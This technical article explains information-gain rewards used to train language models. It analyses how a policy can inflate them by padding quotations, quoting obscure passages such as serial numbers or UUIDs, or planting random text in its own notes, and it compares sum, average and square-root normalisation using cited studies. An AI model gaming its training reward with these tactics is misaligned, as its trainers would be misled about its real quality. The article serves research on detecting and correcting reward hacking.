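# How information-gain rewards for language models can be gamed with long or obscure text

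## What an information-gain reward is

In language model training, an information-gain reward measures how much easier one piece of text becomes to predict when another is available. Suppose a model answers a question about a long contract and quotes a clause from it. If the clause is hard for a second model to predict on its own but easy to predict with the contract in view, then the quotation evidently came from the contract, and the first model earns a high score. This reward is attractive because it needs only two probability calculations, and nobody has to mark by hand which passages of the contract are important.

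The score also depends on a quotation's length and obscurity, which have little to do with relevance. A long quotation has more words that can add to the score, and an obscure one scores higher because there is more uncertainty to remove. A model trained on the reward may therefore drift toward long or obscure text, and researchers have proposed several fixes. Simple arithmetic on probabilities explains both the problem and the fixes.

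### Probabilities, logarithms and nats

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In an illustration from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

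A language model can also score text that already exists. At each point, the program gives the model the real text so far, regardless of what the model would have predicted, and records the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. This is called teacher forcing, and it works on any text, including text written by a different model.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a thousand tokens each have a probability of 0.1, the product is 10 to the power of −1000, too small for a computer's ordinary number format. Software therefore works with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition: log(a × b) = log a + log b. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) make this point in an earlier draft chapter of the same textbook, where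 "log" means the natural logarithm unless they state another base.

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so we flip the sign for convenience. A token's negative log-probability is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability falls. It is 0.69 at a probability of one half, 2.30 at one tenth, and 4.61 at one hundredth. These values use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability and equals about 1.44 bits.

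A long text accumulates more nats than a short one simply because it has more tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin recommend a per-token measure for comparing texts of different lengths. The measure commonly used in work on information gain is the average negative log-probability per token. The prior uncertainty, L(s), is this average when the verifier, the model that supplies the probabilities, sees the text s with no supporting document. The posterior uncertainty, L(s|c), is the average when the verifier also sees some context c, such as a document, a set of search results or a chain of reasoning.

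### Training on a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs. A scoring rule gives each output a number, called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Many current methods compare an output's reward with the rewards of others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear account of the best-known version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a question and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Adding the same constant to all eight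 rewards would not change these values, because they depend only on differences within the group.

If all eight attempts fail, they all score exactly the mean, and the group provides no signal about what to change. A reward that depends only on the final answer is sparse in this sense, and the problem gets worse as tasks get longer and successes rarer. Even when some attempts succeed, GRPO applies one number to every token of an output, so a well-chosen search query and a useless one in the same successful attempt receive equal credit. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, argue that for models that look up documents as they reason, the signal is sparse and late, and cannot distinguish between search steps that are equally far from the answer. An information-gain reward is one way to get a denser signal,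 because it gives a graded score to an intermediate step such as a quotation, a search or a question to the user.

### Gain for one text, and gain on average

Suppose a tenant asks when the rent is due, and a letter from the landlord contains the answer. We score the phrase "due on 14 March", treating it as four tokens. The probabilities below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in a real training run.

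| Token | Probability without the letter | Probability with the letter | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| due | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 14 | 0.02 | 0.625 | 3.44 |
| March | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| Whole phrase | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 6.91 |

The pointwise information gain of a context c for a text s is log p(s|c) − log p(s). The letter makes the phrase 1,000 times as probable, so the total gain is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.91 nats, which is also the sum of the four rows. Dividing the total by the four tokens gives the absolute gain, 1.73 nats per token. This equals L(s) − L(s|c), or 2.30 − 0.58. Most of the total comes from "14" and "March", the two tokens that a reader could not have guessed without the letter.

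A pointwise gain can be negative. If the letter had named 3 April, the verifier would presumably have given "14 March" a lower probability with the letter than without it.

Information theory has a long-established quantity with a very similar formula, the mutual information between two variables. It is the average of the pointwise gain over the joint distribution of texts and contexts, that is, over all pairs of text and context, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs:

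I(S; C) = Σ p(s, c) × [log p(s|c) − log p(s)]

Mutual information is an average that weights each pointwise gain by how often it occurs. Suppose the landlord sets the date at 14 March nine times in ten and at 3 April one time in ten, and the letter always states the date plainly. A March letter raises the probability of the right date from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.11 nats. An April letter raises it from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 2.30 nats. The mutual information is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33 nats. The April gain is about twenty times the March gain, and on its own it doesn't reflect the fact that only one letter in ten gives the April date.

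*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) applies the averaged version to language models. Its formula takes the entropy of the model's output, which is the average negative log-probability over everything the model might write, and subtracts the average entropy that remains once the model has seen a context. Hu and colleagues prove that this expected gain is never negative if the model updates its beliefs as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. Language models are not ideal reasoners, and the gain can be negative in individual cases even for an ideal one. A misleading search result, for example, can leave a model less certain than before, which makes the reward negative. Hu and colleagues consider this useful because it discourages searches that confuse the model.

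People train on the pointwise version, even though the average is much better behaved, mostly because nobody can compute the average. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) start from expected information gain but abandon it as intractable, because it requires summing over every goal a user might have and every reply the user might give. They instead score the one exchange that took place. This is a reasonable substitute, but theorems about mutual information do not automatically apply to it.

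### Three designs

Rewards called "information gain", or based on the same idea, work quite differently from one another. The most important differences are which text the verifier scores and who wrote it.

In one design, the policy writes the text that the verifier scores. In *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a policy quotes passages from a long document as it reasons. Part of its reward depends on how much more predictable each quotation becomes to a separate, frozen verifier when the verifier is given the question and the document. The document is fixed, but the policy chooses the quotation, which is the s in L(s) − L(s|c).

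In another design, the verifier scores a fixed target text that the policy did not write, and the policy influences only the context. The clarification system that Deng and colleagues built works this way. A customer gives a shopping assistant a vague instruction. The policy may ask one follow-up question, and a simulated customer replies. The training data already contain a written statement of what the customer really wants, and the reward is how much the question and reply raise that statement's average log-probability per token. A question that draws out the missing detail scores well. If the policy asks nothing, the log-probability does not change and the reward is zero. The policy cannot make the target statement longer or stranger, because it was written before training began.

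Papers use different fixed targets. In *InfoMem* (2026), the policy reads a long text in chunks and keeps a running memory. The target is the reference answer, which the verifier scores with and without the final memory. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses the next token of ordinary training text as the target and a chain of reasoning as the context. Hu and colleagues target the meaning of the correct answer rather than its exact wording. They sample many answers from the model, group those that mean the same thing (so "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count together), and reward a rise in the log-probability of the correct group. They also considered rewarding any fall in uncertainty across all the groups, and noticed that a model could then earn a positive reward by becoming confidently wrong.

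Some methods reward uncertainty itself, which is not strictly an information gain because it doesn't compare uncertainty before and after. Dai and colleagues, for example, add a curiosity bonus that rises with the average negative log-probability the policy gives its own answer, to encourage the policy to explore unfamiliar lines of reasoning. This bonus is still relevant here because it directly rewards a quantity of the same kind as L(s), the term that obscure text inflates.

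### Reward hacking and the precedent of length

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Definitions differ on whether the true objective has to get worse. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define hacking as optimisation that shifts a model toward outputs that maximise the proxy reward used in training and degrade the true objective, which nobody can observe directly. Under the broader definition in another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the policy only has to improve the measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts rather than by improving the intended outcome. The broader definition suits information gain better, because a policy can earn reward by padding its quotations even if its answers get neither better nor worse.

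Reward optimisation usually follows Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues explain that early in training, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality. Stronger optimisation then pushes the policy toward unusual outputs, where a high proxy reward is no longer a reliable sign of quality. For an information-gain reward on quotations, relevance is the true objective and the drop in negative log-probability is the proxy.

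*EvalSafetyGap* also warns against pooling every kind of reward hacking into one rate, because the term covers distinct mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the environment that runs the code, and neglecting qualities that no one measures. Padding a quotation to collect more information gain doesn't fit neatly into any of these, though it is perhaps closest to exploiting a learned reward model, since the verifier is also a trained network. But the verifier's probabilities may be accurate, in which case the fault would lie in the formula that turns them into a reward.

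Learned reward models are nonetheless the obvious precedent, because length has been a problem for them for years. Such a model learns from pairs of answers in which one was preferred, then scores new answers during reinforcement learning. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the resulting rise in reward came from longer answers. They sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and checked how far the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human preference labels, reinforcement learning raised the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens and the average reward by 0.82. Among answers of similar length, the reward rose by only 0.02, about 2% of the total gain. The same share was 27% on a set of synthetic dialogues and 53% on technical questions.

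They then discarded the learned reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. But the length-only model's answers averaged just 118 tokens, and picking the longest of eight samples from the original model produced longer answers that did worse, so training on length evidently changed more than the answers' length.

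The bias toward length comes at least partly from the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, and a reward model can learn this correlation. Wang and colleagues still rank exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking in language models. They also report that some reward models that grade individual reasoning steps give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same.

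In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified reward raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so the higher score did not require longer answers.

Correcting length bias is harder than detecting it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older reward model favours verbose answers, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise them. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods for removing the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had good reason to prefer the longer answer. A blunt length penalty does damage because longer answers are sometimes better.

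An information-gain reward doesn't use human preferences, so it cannot pick up a bias toward long text from human labellers. If it favours long or obscure text, the cause must be how the reward is calculated, combined with the policy's freedom to choose what the verifier scores.

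## Why the model's choice of text sets the size of the reward

The total gain of a quotation is the product of three numbers, and a policy that writes the quotation controls two of them. By definition, total gain is T × (L(s) − L(s|c)). Dividing the bracket by L(s) and multiplying by it again changes nothing, as long as L(s) is above zero, and gives

total gain = T × L(s) × (1 − L(s|c)/L(s))

The factors are the text's length in tokens, its prior uncertainty per token, and its relative gain, which is the share of that uncertainty that the context removes. For the phrase "due on 14 March" from the landlord's letter, they are 4 tokens, 2.30 nats per token and 0.75, which multiply to the same 6.91 nats as before.

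The policy sets T by deciding how much to quote and L(s) by deciding which passage to quote. Doubling either one doubles the reward if the other factors stay the same. Relative gain has much less room to grow, because it cannot exceed 1. Suppose a policy already copies accurately enough that its quotations have a relative gain of 0.9. Perfect copying would raise its reward by only 11%, while quoting twice as much text, or text that is twice as hard to predict, would raise it by 100%.

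None of the three factors measures relevance to the question. The verifier computes L(s) without seeing the question. Relative gain comes closest, but it measures how well the verifier can predict the text from the context, and given a contract, the verifier can predict the page footers about as well as the termination clause.

The question can have some influence on the reward if the verifier receives it together with the document, as in LongR. Yu and colleagues tested this by changing only the question while comparing two quotations that each contained a random identifier. The quotation that answered the question had the higher relative gain in every example, although irrelevant quotations could still receive positive rewards. But the question acts only through L(s|c), so it can remove only the uncertainty that the document leaves. If a quotation has 100 nats of prior uncertainty and the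 document removes 92, a question that fits the quotation perfectly adds at most 8.

### The surprisal ceiling

T × L(s) equals −log p(s), the surprisal of the whole text, and the total gain cannot exceed it. The gain reaches this limit when the context makes the text certain, because p(s|c) is then 1 and its logarithm is 0. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (Williams, 2022) gives the general rule that the pointwise mutual information of two events is at most the smaller of −log p(x) and −log p(y). Rare events can therefore reach the highest scores. For quotations, the second limit is the surprisal of the document, which rarely matters because it is tens of thousands of nats for a long contract.

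Yu and colleagues call the raw gain unbounded, although it has a bound for any given text. The policy chooses the text, and that choice determines the bound.

A verbatim quotation gets close to its ceiling because language models are good at copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the mechanism. Attention heads are the parts of a model that retrieve information from earlier tokens, and an induction head is one that specialises in continuing repeated patterns. If the current token is A, the head finds an earlier A and makes B, the token that followed it, more probable as the next token. This works even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the model doesn't need to understand the text or to have been trained on it.

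A verifier that has the document is therefore uncertain mainly at the start of a quotation, when the quotation could still come from many passages. If the text were known to be an exact copy from somewhere in a 30,000-token document, identifying the starting point would take log 30,000, or about 10 nats, of information, however long the quotation was. A real verifier isn't told in advance that the text is a copy, so it needs somewhat more.

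Measurements are consistent with this explanation. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examines tokens that a model predicted well even though the words before them were rare in its training data. In 61% of these cases, the preceding token had already appeared in the same text with the same continuation, compared with 11.2% in the rest of the corpus. When Yu and colleagues moved a relevant sentence to the beginning, middle and end of a document, its mean gain stayed at 85% or 86% of the maximum.

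Language models still copy imperfectly. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) finds that standard models fail a trivial copying task when the vocabulary is large. In another test, models had to retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in filler text up to 16 times as long as their pretraining texts. A standard model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 49.7% on average, and adding a component built for copying raised this to 54.8%. In a model whose attention covered only 256 tokens at a time, the same component raised the score from 14.3% to 99.4%. These are small models working well beyond their training lengths, so a verifier in ordinary use should copy better. Better copying would bring the reward for every quotation, relevant or not, closer to its ceiling.

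Paraphrases can also earn a reward. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies a second group of attention heads that copy meaning instead of exact tokens. Models use these heads for translation and loose copying. A document should therefore make a paraphrase of its contents easier to predict, though probably not by as much as an exact quotation, because a paraphrase can be worded in many ways. A policy that restates a clause in plain English would then earn less than one that copies the legal wording.

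The total gain of an accurate verbatim quotation is therefore only slightly below its surprisal, so ranking such quotations by total gain is almost the same as ranking them by how improbable they were without the document.

### Four quotations compared

Suppose a user asks how much notice a supplier must give to end a contract. The model could quote the clause that states the notice period, or that clause plus the boilerplate around it. It could also quote an irrelevant serial number from the equipment list, or a common-sense sentence about the parties keeping each other informed. The token counts and uncertainties below are invented.

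| Quotation | Tokens | Prior uncertainty | Posterior uncertainty | Total gain | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant fact | 20 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 45 | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| Same fact, padded | 100 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 135 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Irrelevant serial number | 20 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 92 | 4.60 | 0.92 |
| Common-sense sentence | 20 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The padded quotation has the highest total gain, three times that of the bare fact. Its 80 boilerplate tokens are easier to predict than the fact, at 1.25 nats each, but together they add 90 nats to the total.

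Padding reduces the score under absolute gain, because the boilerplate lowers the average. The serial number scores highest instead, about twice as high as the relevant fact.

The first three quotations have nearly the same relative gain, and only the common-sense sentence scores clearly lower. Using relative gain leaves little advantage for padded or obscure text, but it doesn't favor relevant text either.

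GRPO would compare each attempt's reward with the group's mean and divide the difference by the standard deviation to get an advantage. Suppose the policy makes four attempts, each containing one of these quotations, and the reward is total gain. The mean is 69.5 and the standard deviation is 48.6, so the padded quotation gets an advantage of +1.35, the serial number +0.46, and the concise relevant fact −0.50. Training would therefore make the best quotation less likely. With absolute gain as the reward, the serial number gets +1.56 and the relevant fact +0.08, so training would barely reinforce the relevant fact.

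Real systems usually add a reward for a correct final answer, which helps if bad quotations lead to wrong answers. But if all four attempts reach the same answer, the answer reward cancels out, and the quotations alone determine which attempt the optimiser reinforces.

### Why the bound on mutual information gives no protection

The mutual information between texts and contexts cannot exceed the entropy of the texts, which is their average surprisal. Because this average is weighted by the verifier's own probabilities, the bound does not limit what a policy can earn from obscure text. A text with very high surprisal has a very low probability, so it adds little to the average. For example, a text with a probability of one in a million has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, but it adds at most 0.000014 nats to the mutual information.

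During training, the weights come from the policy. For a given document c, the expected reward is

Σ π(s|c) × [log p(s|c) − log p(s)]

where π(s|c) is the probability that the policy writes s, and p still stands for the verifier's probabilities. Nothing forces π to be small where p(s) is small. The policy can increase the sum by shifting probability toward the texts with the largest gains, and the highest possible value comes from always writing the single best one. The one-in-a-million text can then contribute up to 13.8 nats, a million times its maximum contribution to the mutual information.

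The landlord's letters are a small example of this. A policy that could choose which letter counted toward its reward would pick the rare April one every time and earn about seven times the mutual information.

Changing how rare the events are can move pointwise mutual information and mutual information in opposite directions. Williams shows this with historical data on smallpox patients in Sheffield, of whom 11.7% were unvaccinated and 10.1% died. The pointwise mutual information between being unvaccinated and dying is 2.300 bits, and the mutual information of the whole table is 0.108 bits. He then rescales the table so that half the patients are unvaccinated and half die, while keeping the odds ratio, a standard measure of association, the same. The pointwise mutual information falls to 0.705 bits, and the mutual information rises to 0.310 bits.

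The average reward still measures how much prediction improves when the policy does not choose the scored text. RLP scores ordinary training text, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that its expected reward over real data equals the drop in cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the true next token. The data determine how often each token is scored, so the policy cannot increase its reward by seeking out rare tokens.

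Selecting text for high surprisal does not select for quality either. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, asked people to rate stories and summaries written by models and by humans. Highly rated texts tended to have a surprisal close to the model's entropy, and texts within one standard deviation of that value were rated higher on average than other texts. Most of the poorly rated stories were too predictable, so the study is stronger evidence against dull text than against obscure text. Still, it suggests that quality peaks at moderate surprisal, whereas the total gain from accurate copying keeps rising as surprisal increases.

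### Rare words and pointwise mutual information

Computational linguists have known about this bias for decades. Since about 1990 they have used pointwise mutual information to find words that belong together, such as "carbon" and "dioxide". The score is log [p(x, y)/(p(x) × p(y))], which equals log p(x|y) − log p(x), so it is the total gain with single words in place of a quotation and a document. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) works out the extreme case, in which two words only ever occur together. Then p(x, y), p(x) and p(y) are all equal, and the score simplifies to log 1/p(x), which is exactly the surprisal ceiling. The rarer such a pair is, the higher it scores.

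A textbook appendix, *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, shows the effect in a small table of word counts. "Cherry" occurs with "pie" 442 times out of 486, and "strawberry" occurs with "sugar" 19 times out of 80. "Cherry" and "pie" are much more closely connected, but their PMI is only 4.38 bits, compared with 5.51 for "strawberry" and "sugar", mainly because "sugar" is rare in the table.

Part of the problem in word statistics is that small counts give unreliable probabilities. More data or a better verifier would help with this, but the score favors rare events even when the probabilities are exact. When Williams holds the odds ratio at 16 and lowers each event's probability from 0.5 to 0.001, the score rises from 0.678 to 3.958 bits.

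Length has a similar effect, because long phrases are rare. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019) describes an attempt to match each unit of a neural network to the phrase with the highest pointwise score. The method favoured long phrases whether or not they had much to do with the unit. *PMI-Masking* (2020) reports a problem much like padding. A simple extension of the score to three-word phrases ranks "Kuala Lumpur is" about 43,000th in a large corpus and "editor in chief" only 210,000th. "Kuala Lumpur" scores so highly that the phrase still ranks well when a useless word is added.

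A preference for rare events is sometimes desirable. Williams cites the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's argument that a coincidence is suspicious only if the events are rare. Drug-safety researchers use the same ratio to flag possible side effects because they want to notice unusual combinations of a drug and a symptom.

For quotations, Bayes' rule shows what the preference is good for. If the verifier's probabilities are consistent with one another, then

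log p(s|c) − log p(s) = log p(c|s) − log p(c)

The document c is fixed, so the text with the highest total gain is the one that best identifies the document. A serial number does this extremely well because it may appear in only one contract, while thousands of contracts have a clause requiring thirty days' notice. Information gain is therefore good evidence of where a quotation came from, but not of whether it answers the question. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, identify a similar omission in a reward for obeying formatting constraints. That reward ignores how likely the response was given the request alone, and training on it lowered average response quality from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale.

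### Gibberish, repetition and planted text

Obscure text raises the reward only if the document helps to predict it, so a policy gains almost nothing by inventing gibberish. A string of 100 random tokens at 10 nats each has a surprisal of 1,000 nats, so the ceiling on its reward is very high. But the document doesn't help to predict the string, so the relative gain is about zero, and so is the reward, which is the product of the two. The gain may even be negative, since a verifier given a contract assigns more probability to contract language and less to random tokens. Gibberish is rewarded only when the reward measures surprise alone and doesn't subtract the posterior uncertainty.

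To exploit information gain, the policy has to quote obscure passages that really are in the document. This makes the behaviour harder to catch, because a check for fabricated quotations would find none. Quoting random strings can earn especially large rewards. A randomly generated UUID, a standard 36-character identifier, contains 122 random bits, or about 85 nats, so copying one accurately could earn nearly twice as much as the 20-token relevant fact in the table.

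The ceiling can also limit the reward for good quotations. If the verifier can already predict a famous legal passage almost perfectly, with a prior uncertainty of 0.1 nats per token, 50 tokens of it can earn at most 5 nats, even if the passage is exactly what the user needs.

Repeating a good quotation adds little to the reward, so successful padding needs new text from the document. The verifier predicts each token from all the earlier tokens of the same text, so it can predict a second copy from the first without the document. Suppose the policy writes the serial number from the table twice, and the verifier's uncertainty about the second copy is 0.4 nats per token with or without the document. The length doubles to 40 tokens, but the average prior uncertainty falls from 5.0 to 2.7 nats per token, and the total gain stays at 92 nats.

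Gibberish can earn a large reward again if the policy also writes part of the context. For example, if the context includes the policy's own notes, the policy could write 100 random tokens there and then quote them. The verifier would find the string almost impossible to predict without the notes but could copy it with them, so the gain could approach the full 1,000 nats. LongR prevents this because its context contains only the question and the document, neither of which the policy writes.

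## Length: sums, averages and square roots

An obvious way to stop a policy from padding its text is to divide the total gain by something that grows with length. Dividing by the number of tokens, T, gives the absolute gain, which is an average. Dividing by the square root of T is a compromise between the sum and the average. The divisor determines how informative the next token must be to raise the reward.

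### What one more token earns

Suppose a text of T tokens has a total gain of G, and the policy appends one more token with a gain of g. The verifier predicts each token from the ones before it, so the new token doesn't change the earlier gains.

If the reward is the sum, it rises from G to G + g, so any token with a positive gain increases it, even if the gain is 0.001 nats.

If the reward is the average gain per token, adding a token raises it when the token's gain, g, is greater than the current average, G/T. This follows from (G + g)/(T + 1) > G/T, which simplifies to g > G/T.

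If the reward is G/√T, it rises when (G + g)/√(T + 1) > G/√T. Solving for g gives

g > G × (√(1 + 1/T) − 1)

Unless T is very small, √(1 + 1/T) is close to 1 + 1/(2T), so the condition becomes g > G/(2T), which means the new token's gain has to exceed half the current average.

We can check this with the quotation of the relevant fact from the supplier contract. It had 20 tokens and a total gain of 45 nats, an average of 2.25 per token, so the break-even point should be near half that, or 1.125. The reward starts at 45/√20, or 10.06. Adding a token with a gain of 1.0 lowers it to 10.04, and adding one with a gain of 1.2 instead raises it to 10.08. The exact break-even point is 1.11.

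The boilerplate in the padded version of that quotation gained 1.125 nats per token, just enough to raise the reward under the square root. Each boilerplate token also lowers the average, which lowers the threshold the next token has to meet. The full padded quotation's reward is 135/√100, or 13.5, which is 34% more than the bare fact's. Padding tripled the reward under a sum and cut it by 40% under an average, so the square root reduces the incentive to pad that a sum creates but doesn't remove it.

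The rules also differ in where they tell a policy to stop. Suppose a reply could contain up to five sentences of 20 tokens each, with the most informative first:

| Sentences | Gain per token in the last sentence | Sum | Average | Sum divided by √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 40 | 2.00 | 8.94 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 70 | 1.75 | 11.07 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 88 | 1.47 | 11.36 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 96 | 1.20 | 10.73 |
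| 5 | 0.1 | 98 | 0.98 | 9.80 |

The sum is highest with all five sentences, the average with one, and the sum divided by the square root of length with three. The square-root version peaks only because later sentences add less and less. If a document can keep adding equally informative text, each doubling of its length raises that reward by 41%.

All of this assumes that the total gain is positive. When it is negative, dividing by length rewards padding, because tokens with no gain raise the average towards zero.

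### The CTRL-RAG reward

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried all three rules in *CTRL-RAG* while training models to answer questions from retrieved documents. For each training question, they know which documents support the answer and which are noise. To compute their contrastive likelihood reward, they take the log-likelihood of the model's whole response given the question and all the documents. They then recompute it with each supporting document removed in turn, and subtract the lowest result from the original value. This difference is the total gain from the most critical supporting document. If it exceeds 1 nat, the reward is the difference divided by √T. Otherwise the reward is zero.

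For example, suppose a 100-token response has a log-likelihood of −80 with every document present, −95 without the first supporting document, and −120 without the second. The second document is the critical one, so the gain is 40 nats and the reward is 40/√100, or 4.

The threshold removes the incentive to pad a response whose gain is negative. Tan and colleagues chose its value after finding that over 95% of responses scoring below 1 contained nothing recognisable from the supporting documents. But they apply it to the summed gain before dividing by √T, so long responses pass more easily. A 20-token response needs an average gain of 0.05 nats per token, while a 1,000-token response needs only 0.001.

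Because the policy scores its own responses in this design, it can raise its reward either by making a response more likely with all the documents or by making it less likely without the critical one. During training, the perplexity of responses (a measure of how poorly the model predicts them) dropped early and then levelled off when they were scored with all the documents, but rose steadily when they were scored without the critical one. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to rely on the documents instead of its memory, which is probably part of the explanation. *SignRAG* (2026) uses a per-token average to reward a sign-language translator for using retrieved material. It computes the likelihood without that material using a frozen model, to stop the translator from raising its reward by lowering that likelihood.

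Tan and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 74,109 examples from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. They then applied GRPO with eight responses per question. They left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model because training collapsed within 20 steps at every penalty strength they tried.

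The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks. "Combined" multiplies the contrastive reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1 within each group, by a reward for a correct answer, so a wrong answer gets a reward of zero.

| Model and mode | Fine-tuning only | Correctness reward | Correctness and citations | Contrastive reward | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, with reasoning | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
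| 8B, without reasoning | 72.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| 30B, with reasoning | 80.3 | 83.1 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| 30B, without reasoning | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.1 |

The contrastive reward beats the correctness reward in all four rows, even though it never checks the answer. But some of the margins are fragile. In the second row, 2.5 points of the 2.7-point margin come from one biomedical benchmark, PubMed. On PRGB, which tests whether answers follow the documents, the contrastive reward's lead over the correctness reward ranges from 0 to 3.6 points in Tan and colleagues' table, although they write that it wins every comparison on PRGB by more than 3 points.

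### What happened to length

All of those results use the square root. In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues varied the divisor and tracked how long the responses became.

Without normalisation, the model quickly learned to write verbose, highly repetitive responses that consistently reached the maximum generation length. With division by T, response length stayed flat, and learning reportedly slowed significantly. With division by √T, length rose at first and then stabilised.

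This matches the marginal rules well, but the evidence is thin because the results appear only as curves of response length against training steps. Tan and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the unnormalised reward or for division by T, and the ablations in their tables (tests that change one component at a time) don't vary the divisor. The curves support the claims about length, but only Tan and colleagues' description supports the claims that division by T impedes learning and that the square root strikes the best balance with performance.

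The plain sum rewards repetition because any positive gain counts, even though a second copy of a passage gains almost nothing. Tan and colleagues observe that the gains of individual tokens are rarely exactly zero. If repeated text gains just 0.01 nats per token, 5,000 tokens of it add 50 nats, more than the whole 20-token fact does.

They also noticed that repeated citations score much lower than the first ones. This happens because the model can predict the repeats from the earlier citations, and it would happen under any of the three rules. The square root, which they credit, can't be the cause because √T divides every token's score in a response by the same number.

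GRPO may also have affected the curves. The version that Tan and colleagues use divides each response's contribution to the training loss by its length, and *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this division introduces a length bias. The same negative advantage pushes down each token in a 2,000-token response a tenth as hard as each token in a 200-token response, so training discourages long bad responses less than short ones. All three runs presumably shared this feature, so it doesn't explain why they differed, but it could have made the growth under the plain sum worse.

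A similar pattern appears elsewhere in training. Reinforcement learning methods usually limit the influence of any output whose probability has changed by more than a certain threshold since the model generated it. In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied how this threshold should depend on length when it applies to a whole output. With a fixed threshold, responses grew extremely long, and much of the extra text was filler. With a threshold proportional to length, the model struggled to write longer responses, especially in the smaller of the two models tested. With a threshold proportional to the square root of length, responses reached a moderate length, and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 49.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.8% and 47.0% for the other two thresholds. The experiment rewarded correct answers, so it provides no direct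 evidence about information-gain rewards.

The way noise grows with length suggests a reason for choosing a square root over some other compromise between a sum and an average. The log-probability change for a whole output is a sum over its tokens, and Mao and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that the spread of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens, T. Their measurements on 217,454 outputs agree. If the token gains were pure noise around zero, dividing their sum by √T would keep the noise the same size at every length. An average gain of *a* nats per token would become *a* × √T, which still grows with length. Dividing by √T therefore counts a long run of moderately informative tokens as stronger evidence of grounding than a short one, much as a statistician trusts an average more when the sample is larger. Tan and colleagues argue for the square root more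 informally, as a length penalty mild enough to allow long responses that are informative.

### When the sum is a penalty

Summing a penalty over tokens has the opposite effect and favours short text. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) uses a penalty to keep a model close to its teacher. With a fixed coefficient, the summed penalty grows in proportion to the length of the output, so the method uses the average instead. *Limite 1B* (2026) also replaces sums with averages when training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, because with sums the gap between two responses partly reflects their lengths.

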